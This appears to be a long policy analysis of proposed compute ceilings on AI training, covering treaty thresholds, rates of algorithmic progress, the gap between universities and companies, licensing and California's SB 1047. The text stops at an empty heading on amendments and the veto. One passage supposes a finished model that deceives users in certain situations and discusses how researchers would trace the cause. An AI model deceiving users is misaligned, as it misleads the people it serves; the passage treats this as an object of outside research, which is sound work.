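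The researchers extrapolate very far from small models. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and training a model of that size on the usual 20 tokens per parameter takes only about 10^17 FLOP. The result is also sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTMs, a design that few people have tried to scale up. The study relies on other people's estimates for improvements in data and doesn't cover any innovation after 2023.

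Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that a ceiling at MIRI's levels would have prevented the progress of those years. The transformer took little compute to develop, and the team estimates that its advantage was already about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, so researchers could notice it without a huge run. The 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP figure is only slightly above the Monitored Threshold, so developers limited to 10^22 could have had nearly all of the 3,360-fold gain.

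A ceiling is a bigger obstacle to methods that look useless or harmful in small tests. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues looked for such methods in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) by training models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. One method they tested was sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain, 50 million parameters | Compute-equivalent gain, 110 million parameters |
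|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two combined with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed at the smaller size but did almost no harm at the larger one. A researcher limited to the smaller size would have dropped it. The team classed the methods in the last three rows as independent of compute because they helped at both sizes. Sanderson and colleagues take them as evidence that progress would continue even if nobody could get more compute. That seems right, but the methods' combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two small models aren't enough to show whether it would keep falling.

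Better evidence of shrinking gains comes from research on optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several of which their inventors had described as twice as fast. Some of that advantage came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied set-up, changing a single setting made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast for models with about 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

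A university that tested a new optimizer only on the smallest model would therefore overestimate its value. But the decline was visible well below MIRI's thresholds. The largest runs in the study used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a seventh of the Monitored Threshold.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also reports that some optimizers lose their advantage over AdamW as models grow, but it ranks the rest differently. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to how much text the models processed at each step and how carefully each team tuned the optimizers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the fastest group of optimizers keeps its lead if researchers adjust the settings properly for each model size. Some of the apparent dependence on scale may therefore come from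 poor tuning.

For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that methods that look best with little compute can be worse with a lot, because their performance levels off at different points. The paper argues that the need for large experiments has sidelined most academics, and it offers a partial remedy, which is to fit a curve to the early part of a run and predict where performance will level off. If such predictions are reliable, researchers under a ceiling could identify the better method without completing the large run, although they couldn't use it at full scale.

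Data on finished models don't settle the question either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a system's capability with a straight line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

If better algorithms raise b, developers gain the same amount at every budget, but if they raise k, large developers gain more. That paper's main estimate assumes that only b changes, and the paper leaves tests of the alternative to future work.

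Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how much depends on this. In the usual model, capability is the product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T. Under a ceiling T stays fixed, but capability can keep rising with A. They contrast this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability rises only if developers can use more compute, so a ceiling would end progress.

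A ceiling would probably still slow AI research, but perhaps by less than the historical pattern suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because they expected to have ever more compute. A permanent ceiling would give researchers a reason to look for methods that work below it.

### How much a fixed ceiling would slow progress

A ceiling stops growth in training compute whether or not it affects the search for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year. Together, these raise "effective compute", the product of the two, 12- to 15-fold a year.

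If training compute were frozen and algorithms kept improving as before, effective compute would grow only threefold a year. That is about 40% to 45% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale, which matches how capability has tended to rise with compute. The figure would be about 25% if algorithms improved 1.6-fold a year, and about 60% if they improved tenfold.

A ceiling too high to affect universities could still cause this slowdown. Ceilings of 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP would both stop the growth in training compute, and almost no academic could afford a run at either level. The lower ceiling would also limit new models to a hundredth of the compute allowed under the higher one.

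The slowdown wouldn't last, because a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms makes up for a hundredfold cut in compute in a little over four years. To prevent this, a government would have to slow research on algorithms too. But a compute limit low enough to stop another discovery like the transformer would need to be below 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about what one H100 performs in 29 hours. Such a limit would end most academic research on training before it had much effect on the discoveries that need the least compute.

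A ceiling might make companies' research less productive in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Companies presumably think these experiments are worth the money. But nobody outside the companies knows how large the individual runs are, and if the compute is spread over thousands of small runs, a limit per run wouldn't affect them. Research on whether more staff can make up for less compute has been inconclusive.

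AI systems now do some of this work themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Limits on training FLOP don't cover that use. If AI agents can plan better small experiments, or learn more from each one, Barnett's catalog may overstate how much compute future discoveries will need.

### A ban on research by subject

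MIRI proposes directly restricting research on better algorithms, however little compute it uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it unavoidable here.

The restriction is narrower in Scher and colleagues' draft than in the treaty draft that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

| Subject | Narrower draft | Broader draft |
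|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Improvements that would "significantly" raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed | Improvements to the methods behind the most advanced models that would raise abilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use |
| Training outside large data centres | Methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that are designed to evade the FLOP limits | All distributed training methods, and methods designed for consumer or other widely available hardware |
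| AI other than machine learning | Only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence | All research |
| Specific applications, such as medicine | Allowed and encouraged if the work doesn't advance general abilities | No stated exception in the article on research |

Both drafts also restrict work on better AI chips and on how to manufacture them.

For an academic far below the compute ceiling, a draft's wording matters more than its FLOP limit. For example, none of the runs in Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers was large enough to need approval. The narrower draft would probably allow the study because a 10% gain in speed is not dramatic. The broader draft would restrict it if the results could make the most advanced models more efficient to train.

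The rule on consumer hardware would particularly affect universities. Academics with few chips often study how to manage with them. ZeRO-Offload, one of the innovations in Barnett's catalog, lets researchers train larger models with limited GPU memory by moving some of the work to a computer's ordinary processor and memory. It came from industry, but it is the kind of tool a poorly equipped laboratory needs. Under the broader draft, a method's success on cheap machines would be a reason to restrict it.

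The narrower draft may not be so narrow in practice. In their notes on it, Scher and colleagues write that the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", and they include work on inference. This is closer to the broader draft than to the words "significantly" and "dramatically" in their article. They hope the ban will do little harm to research outside AI but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

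Scher and colleagues describe some precedents for such a ban. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. Whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996 the United States also used its arms export rules to restrict cryptography. In a more encouraging example, biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

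A government can control uranium as well as nuclear weapons research, but a new AI training method may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues concede that such small efforts would be hard to detect, especially in other approaches to AI. They expect most researchers to obey the law and suggest starting with restrictions on funding and publication. Universities would be easy to regulate this way because their research depends on public grants and open publication, which a secret project doesn't need.

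MIRI also says its thresholds are a gamble that no illegal research would make superintelligence possible with 10^22 FLOP. If such research seemed likely to succeed, the Monitored Threshold would have to be lowered.

### How a falling limit would reach ordinary research

On the median hardware in language-processing papers from 2025, a week-long run uses 33 times less compute than the Monitored Threshold, and the speed of that hardware had been growing about 1.7-fold a year. The time until such a run reaches the limit is:

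years = ln(33) ÷ [ln(1.7) + ln(yearly reduction in the limit)]

If the limit stays at 10^22 FLOP, a typical academic would start to need approval for an ordinary week's work about 6.7 years from 2025. If the limit falls threefold a year to offset better algorithms, this would happen after about 2.2 years, when the limit would be slightly below 10^21 FLOP.

This calculation assumes 40% utilization, steady growth in academic hardware and a limit that starts to fall in 2025. A treaty that began in 2027 with a limit of 10^22 FLOP would reach the same point about a year and a half later, because academic hardware would already be faster. Even if academic hardware never improved after 2025, a limit that fell to a third of its level each year would reach the compute used in a week-long run in 3.2 years.

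The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain part. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a yearly improvement of about 2.8- to 4-fold. Others are much further apart:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a rate of about 1.6-fold a year for small models when the amount of data stays the same. He used records from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.
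- Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of 2012 to 2023, described above, works out at 2.1-fold a year for models that also grew larger.
- Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates that cover all stages of training. One is 3.5-fold and the other, from Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), is tenfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute with which any model has reached a given score on a set of tests. The author fitted a trend for each score and averaged the trends, using his own judgement about how much weight to give each one.

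These rates measure different things. The 60-fold figure measures how quickly developers catch up with an ability that already exists, which they may do partly by training on text from stronger models, so it is a poor guide to how fast the most advanced AI improves. It may still be relevant under a ceiling, because people would keep using existing models and MIRI's FLOP limits don't count the compute used to generate training text.

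The table shows how a limit would have to fall to offset each rate. The last column shows how quickly developers could make up for a hundredfold cut in compute if the limit didn't fall.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years from 2025 until a week-long academic run reaches the falling limit | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| 2.1-fold | 2.8 | 6.2 |
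| 3-fold | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 3.5-fold | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.8 | 1.1 |

If most gains do depend on scale, the slower rates are more relevant to small runs, and regulators could lower the ceiling more gradually, which would help universities. At the faster rates, no fixed ceiling would slow AI for long, and a falling ceiling would soon interfere with routine academic work.

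The hardware limit would have the same problem. Scher and colleagues note that, without a ban on algorithm research, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink by a factor of three each year, going from 16 H100s to a single H100 in about two and a half years.

A research ban that worked would make it unnecessary to lower the ceiling, which would help some academics and harm others. A biologist who trains models with established methods could keep working under a stable limit of 10^22 FLOP, but a computer scientist trying to improve those methods might have to stop, even if the experiments ran on a single graphics card.

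## Would a ceiling narrow or widen the gap between universities and companies?

A ceiling would narrow the gap in the size of the largest training runs, because companies would have to stop at a level that some public projects can afford. It would not reduce the number of experiments companies can run, and it could make some of their other advantages permanent. Much of the effect would depend on how high the ceiling is and who is allowed to exceed it.

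### How the compute divide opened

The "compute divide" is the gap between the compute available to companies and to universities. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) introduced the term in *The De-democratization of AI*, a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They studied who gained and lost when deep learning took over AI research. The change came suddenly in 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image recognition contest.

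Deep learning had little effect on conferences in other parts of computer science, such as software engineering. Ahmed and Wahed used those conferences to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without deep learning, using a technique called generalized synthetic control. The table shows how the actual numbers differed from that estimate.

| Group | Difference in papers per AI conference per year |
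|---|---|
| Technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The top universities gained almost as much as the companies, partly because companies chose them as research partners. So there is also a gap between rich and poor universities.

These figures show the effect of deep learning as a whole, which made data, skilled staff and compute all more valuable. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count that large companies hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Their evidence about compute comes from comparing the vocabulary of the papers, and they attribute only part of the divergence to compute.

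*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers about 650 notable models and singles out the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Universities produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams of only company researchers produced about 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

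They also examined the hardware in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with company authors used hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30% of them had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. (Chen and colleagues found a difference of only 85% in language processing, but they compared papers on the same topic.)

The newest figures are more lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, and other organisations made two. A university made the remaining one, up from none in 2024, according to Allen and Taufer.

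These counts measure who makes prominent models, so they may miss a university that tests a good idea on a small model. Universities are no longer among the leading builders of large models, but they still contribute ideas, including seven of the 36 training innovations in Barnett's catalog.

### How a ceiling would reduce the difference in scale

The largest commercial runs use around 10^26 FLOP, and a week on typical academic hardware provides about 3 × 10^20. The table shows how a ceiling would change the ratio between the two, and how it compares with the compute used to train Apertus 70B, the largest of the public models described earlier.

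| Largest run a company may do | Compared with a typical academic week | Apertus 70B as a share of that run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (roughly the position today) | 330,000 times as large | 7% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33,000 times | 67% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3,300 times | Above the ceiling |
| 10^22 FLOP | 33 times | Above the ceiling |

A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would help public projects most. A run of that size costs $19 million to $25 million, which is too much for a university department but possible for a national programme. The Swiss team behind Apertus has already trained a model with two-thirds of that compute, so a public consortium could match the largest run allowed to any company. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would also put public projects and companies on equal terms, but both would have to use less compute than they do now.

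Smaller runs need fewer specialists too. Besiroglu and colleagues name engineering skill as one cause of the divide, since training on very large clusters takes dedicated staff, and universities rarely employ them. A run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 970 H100s for a month, which is still a serious engineering job but much easier than a run a hundred times larger.

A ceiling might also make small experiments more informative. Marin predicted the results of its largest run from runs 300 times smaller. If the same ratio held everywhere, predicting the outcome of a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs at least $640,000 to rent. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, predicting the outcome of the largest legal run would cost about $6,400, or take a server with eight H100s 12 days. Many university groups could then show that a method works at or near the ceiling.

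This benefit depends on the rest of the law. Under MIRI's agreement, a university could show that its method was promising, but neither the university nor a company could apply the result above 10^22 FLOP without the technical body's permission.

### Companies could still run far more experiments

A limit on compute per run does not limit the number of runs. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, about 0.6% of the world's AI computing capacity as Stanford HAI reports it (17.1 million H100-equivalents). At 40% utilization, the company could complete about 340 runs of 10^22 FLOP every day. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier, with 10.5 H100-equivalents, would need four weeks to complete one.

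The company would therefore keep a lead of nearly 10,000 to one in total compute. It might do more research than before, because it could no longer use its chips for a few very large runs. If success in research depends largely on how many ideas a team can test, the ceiling would leave the main advantage of a large budget intact.

MIRI's agreement would restrict this a little by counting a large search over training settings as one run, but a company could still test hundreds of unrelated ideas. The ban on certain research would restrict companies more, since much of what they would want to test is better training methods. The ban would also apply to universities, so it would end competition in an area where companies are ahead, but it wouldn't give universities more compute.

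A compute budget for each organisation, one of the designs Barnett describes, would limit the number of runs directly. It would narrow the gap between universities and companies much more than a ceiling on each run would, though a budget high enough for a large company's ordinary business would still be enormous for a university.

The gap would also depend on the supply of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's governing council cap the production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so such a cap would be an abrupt change. Companies that bought early would keep their lead, and a university that had planned to catch up might find few chips for sale. But companies that could no longer do large training runs might rent out their spare chips cheaply, and nobody knows which effect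 would be larger.

### Universities depend on models that companies release

Most academic work on large models starts with a model that somebody else trained. One example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. This dependence has since become normal. Most of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues studied were about running or adapting a model, not pre-training one.

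Companies release models partly because outsiders find faults in them for free, new employees arrive already knowing how to use them, and the company can sell related products. A ceiling wouldn't remove these reasons, but it would limit which models companies could train and release. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of two widely used open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would allow successors trained with the same compute, but a ceiling of 10^24 would rule them out. Universities that use these models would then lose those successors, even though the limit was aimed at companies and the universities had never trained anything comparable themselves.

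A high ceiling could also affect the supply of small models that academics use. Developers often train small models partly on text from larger ones, so if the largest models stopped improving, the small ones would probably improve more slowly.

MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models, which would protect a great deal of current research. A student could still download DeepSeek-R1, examine its internal workings and fine-tune it within the limits on further training. The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also bans possession of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so universities would have to delete all such models, including Apertus 70B and Olmo 3 32B.

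Companies allowed to keep their existing models would also keep the ones they never released for others to download. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which 45 were available through an API, a connection that lets customers send questions to a model on the company's computers. This was the most common arrangement. If training stopped at 10^24 FLOP, the best of these models might remain the most capable in the world for decades, and only their owners could inspect them fully or train them further. At present, a lead of this kind lasts only until somebody trains a better model, which the agreement would prevent.

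For new models, though, universities might depend less on companies. A run at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP costs $1.9 million to $2.5 million, and Marin has trained two models with about that much compute or more, using a small staff and donated chips. Public funders could pay for the largest legal open model every year. The run would need the inspectors' approval, but universities would no longer have to wait for a company to give away a model they couldn't afford to train.

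### Licences favour organisations that are good at getting them

A developer needs permission to run experiments between the compute level where oversight begins and the level where the ban begins. Large companies have lawyers, compliance departments and people who already talk to governments to help them get it, while a professor usually has a university research office and little time.

A licensing system could favour universities that already have more staff, as research funding may do. Allen and Taufer describe a cycle in which universities with more staff to prepare proposals win more grants, which pay for more staff. In March 2026, the US Department of Energy invited proposals for $293 million of AI research and set the first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer suggest that calls like this may favour institutions with established teams and partnerships. In the latest year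 of a survey they cite, research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. The universities outside the top 50 that lost ground after 2012 would be the least prepared for a licensing system.

The 2023 treaty calls for safeguards such as outside audits for runs of 10^21 FLOP or more. Renting the compute for a run at that threshold costs about $2,000, and an outside audit would almost certainly cost more.

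Miotti (2023), who drafted that treaty, sets a still higher standard in the policy paper *Taking control*, which would require developers in the regulated range to give positive evidence that their system was safe. Miotti concedes that experts don't yet know how to do this. A company could assign a team to the problem, but a doctoral student would probably choose a smaller experiment.

MIRI's draft also leaves room for lobbying, because its technical body could grant exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some exceptions could allow runs above the Strict Threshold, and others could make approval the default below it. Universities work in both fields, but companies build most self-driving cars and would have more to gain from lobbying. The draft also allows lighter inspection by foreigners at facilities that are sensitive for national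 security, which might help a company with military contracts but would help few university clusters.

The opposite may be true in some cases. Scher and colleagues think that data centres that once trained the most advanced models may need the closest monitoring, because they could contribute most to a forbidden run. An inspector might reasonably spend months on one of these data centres and an afternoon on a university. But the written rules for approving a run are the same for both.

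### Should an international consortium be exempt?

Some proposals would allow one organisation to exceed the ceiling. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. MAGIC's member states would support it jointly and share the benefits. *Taking control* puts the boundary at 10^24 FLOP, beyond which MAGIC could continue but companies and universities could not.

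Miotti argues that a single project would have no competitors to race against, so it could take the time to learn how to control powerful systems. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also favours a monopoly on developing AGI, partly to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. It uses Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites, as the model for the project.

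Critics reply that an exemption contradicts the reason for the ceiling. If nobody knows how to build such a system safely, an international laboratory doesn't either, and guards and locked doors won't help if the danger comes from the AI itself. Politically, governments may accept a rule that applies to everyone, but once one organisation is exempt, they will ask for more exemptions to cure diseases or protect national security.

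The treaty text is less clear than the policy paper. It doesn't mention MAGIC or exempt anyone from the ban, but it commits countries to negotiate over an international agency. The agency would study highly powerful AI and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The text doesn't settle whether the agency could train models above the ceiling to obtain that evidence.

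Scher and colleagues side with the critics for now. They write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Yet they list the creation of a cautious, globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the restrictions. Both sides can therefore imagine a joint laboratory eventually, but they disagree about whether it should start work before or after researchers solve the main safety problems. The critics have the better argument about the early years. If the reason for a ceiling is that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, exempting a joint laboratory would be inconsistent, because its researchers wouldn't know either.

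Under MAGIC, the main gap would be between universities and one intergovernmental laboratory, rather than between universities and companies. Miotti compares MAGIC to CERN, the European particle physics centre, but visiting university scientists do much of the research at CERN and publish their results. MAGIC would have closed facilities, an isolated network and security clearances. It would recruit leading researchers from around the world, presumably including many professors, and those who stayed at universities might learn little about its work.

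### What independent researchers could still check

Outside researchers test whether companies' claims about their models are true. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics suit this role because their employers don't sell the models and their careers depend on publishing. They mention a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, which reportedly led Google to dismiss an employee who co-wrote it. They also found that teams with more company authors shared less. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, they estimated that a purely academic team would publish its code about 81% of the time and a purely industrial team about 49%.

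A ceiling would affect this work differently depending on whether it involves training.

| Kind of research | Position under MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|
| Questioning a model through an API | No FLOP limit, but the company controls access |
| Examining the internal workings of an open-weight model | No FLOP limit |
| Fine-tuning an existing model to reveal hidden abilities or faults | Free up to 10^22 FLOP; needs approval up to 10^23; banned above that |
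| Training new models to find out what causes a fault | Free up to 10^22 FLOP; needs approval up to 10^24; banned above that |

The limit on fine-tuning is far above what most tests of this kind need. By the usual rule, a researcher could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion additional tokens before reaching the limit of 10^22 FLOP.

Limits on hardware could be a bigger obstacle than limits on FLOP. MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips covers their memory as well as their speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes in half precision. Researchers could compress it to 8 bits per parameter, which would halve its size but might change the behaviour they wanted to study. Otherwise they would have to use a monitored cluster.

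The main loss would be in research on what causes a model's faults. Examining a finished model can show that it deceives users in certain situations. To learn which part of the training produced the deception, it helps to retrain the model with that part changed. Fully open models make this possible in principle, but a second run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. If small models didn't show the same fault, outsiders couldn't test their theories about its cause. Companies would face the same ban but would still have unpublished records of their earlier runs.

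Outside researchers would gain time, however. A thorough study of a large model can take a doctoral student years, and companies now replace their models within months. If the same models stayed in use for a decade, academics could repeat each other's tests and come to understand the models in detail.

Whether they could do so for the most important models depends on access. Developers of 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 did not release the training code, and several of the companies with the largest models no longer disclose their models' parameter counts or how much training data they used. A ceiling would not change that. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend independent auditing and "structured access", in which a company lets approved researchers study a model under controlled conditions without giving them a copy. Governments could require both with or without a ceiling, but the case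 for requiring them would be stronger if a few closed models were to remain dominant for decades.

### AI agents and unequal budgets

Researchers increasingly use AI agents, language models that can use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. Running agents is inference, so the FLOP limits in MIRI's agreement don't apply to it, however much compute it takes.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an experiment run on a small budget at Purdue University. The researchers gave groups of commercial agents a field or topic, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers in optimization and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. The researchers have checked only part of this material, in which they found no major scientific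 error.

The four subscriptions cost a total of $800 a month, and the agents spent much of the time waiting for usage limits to reset. At per-token prices, the first four weeks of work would have cost more than $15,000.

In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The proof-checking program Lean verified the proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate that this work would have cost a customer between several million and ten million dollars. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if it used 100 billion parameters for each token, writing those tokens alone would have taken about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A training run of that size would need approval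 from American and Chinese inspectors, but the same amount of inference would not.

Agents could narrow the gap in one respect, since a small group with a few subscriptions can now attempt work that used to require a large team. But more money buys more attempts, longer searches and access to better models. Gusev and Bernal Neira worry that universities will credit researchers for results that really reflect their budgets. They ask whether institutions should provide computing for agents as a shared resource, as they do with libraries. AI companies can also use their own models before anyone else and without paying retail prices.

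A ceiling on training would leave this inequality in place and might prolong it. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the cost of a given level of ability has fallen five- to tenfold a year on the tests researchers have measured. Costs have fallen partly because new models do the same work for less money. If a treaty restricted new models, better training methods and more efficient chips, prices would probably fall more slowly, and poorer universities would wait longer to afford what richer organisations already had.

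AI agents also make the number of experiments a lab is allowed to run more important. A company with 100,000 chips once needed enough people to plan hundreds of small runs a day and interpret the results. Agents can do more and more of that work, which makes it easier for the company to use its full compute advantage over universities.

Governments might respond by limiting inference as well. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training in their draft because they judged that the models existing then didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control its use, which would require more invasive monitoring. Such controls could reduce the companies' advantage, but they could also bring a university group with four subscriptions under supervision, even if the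 group never trained a model.

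## How have researchers and developers influenced where thresholds fall?

No compute ceiling on experiments seems to be in force anywhere, but scientists and AI companies have fought over milder compute thresholds, and earlier researchers faced limits on work in biology and cryptography. In the recent American disputes, critics have mostly changed which developers a rule covers and what those developers must do, and have rarely changed the FLOP threshold itself.

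### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI models from causing mass casualties or comparable disasters. Its threshold of 10^26 FLOP came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which only required developers to report training runs above that size to the federal government. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the American think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in several US bills to that order.

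SB 1047 attached much heavier duties to the same number. The version that the legislature passed in August 2024, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to do several things before it started to train a covered model:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- make sure that it could shut the model down completely
- write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy, with tests for whether the model or modified copies of it could cause a disaster

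The developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's Attorney General could have sued. The bill set no limit on the size of training runs, but its duties began before training, so they would have applied even to an experiment whose results nobody planned to release.

A new model was covered only if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new one only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The definitions made no exception for universities or research, but academics didn't need one at these levels. The compute threshold for new models is about 15 times what Apertus 70B took, and the fine-tuning threshold is about 36 times the compute used for that model's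 2026 update.

The cost test would have protected universities if the compute threshold had later fallen. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million cost threshold would have changed only with inflation. At October 2026 rental prices and 40% utilization, $100 million pays for 4 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. So even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the law would have applied only to runs at least six times the size of Apertus. The California Legislature also specified that costs be calculated at average market prices, so a project with donated chips, such as Marin, would have had to count what those chips cost to rent.

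The bill's rules for data centres also applied only at a scale far above academic work. They were for clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The operators of these clusters would have had to check on customers buying enough compute to train a covered model.

### What academics and open-source developers objected to

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, made the best-known academic case against SB 1047 in *Fortune* in August 2024, while she was also running an AI company. She argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they had to be able to switch them off and could be held responsible for how other people used them. She said this would hurt universities because their students and researchers depend on those models. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against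 the bill, and Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI sent Wiener joint comments about its effects on open-source development. Meta, Google and OpenAI, which had far more money to spend on lobbying, also opposed it.

Some of the objections concerned costs that universities would bear themselves, and others concerned the loss of models that companies give away.

| Objection | Effect on universities | What the passed bill did |
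|---|---|---|
| Training a model would require protocols and audits | Direct cost | Applied only above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million |
| Smaller models would come under the law as methods improved | Direct cost, some years later | Dropped an early test based on performance |
| People who fine-tuned a large open model would become responsible for it | Direct cost | Applied only from 3 × 10^25 FLOP and above $10 million |
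| Nobody can shut down a model that others have downloaded | Loss of open models | Required shutdown only of copies the developer controlled |
| Developers would answer for harm done with modified copies | Loss of open models | Kept the duty to test for this, with a standard of reasonable care |

The performance test was the most serious direct threat to universities. Early versions of the bill also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Better algorithms would have lowered the effective limit each year. If they improved threefold a year, the rate MIRI relies on, a training run the size of Apertus could have met the test about two and a half years later. Legislators replaced the performance test with the cost test, after which the bill posed almost no direct threat to universities.

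The worry about open models was harder to dismiss. The largest open-weight model of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the bill would not have covered it. Its successors might have passed the bill's threshold of 10^26, and Meta would then have had to assess what other people could do with modified copies. Neither side could prove its guess about whether Meta would have stopped releasing such models.

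Academics also led the defence of the bill. In a joint letter, the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Bengio also answered Li in *Fortune*. Supporters stressed that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million. This was a good answer to the fear that universities would have to comply, but it left largely open the question of what companies would do with their biggest open models.

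### The amendments and the veto

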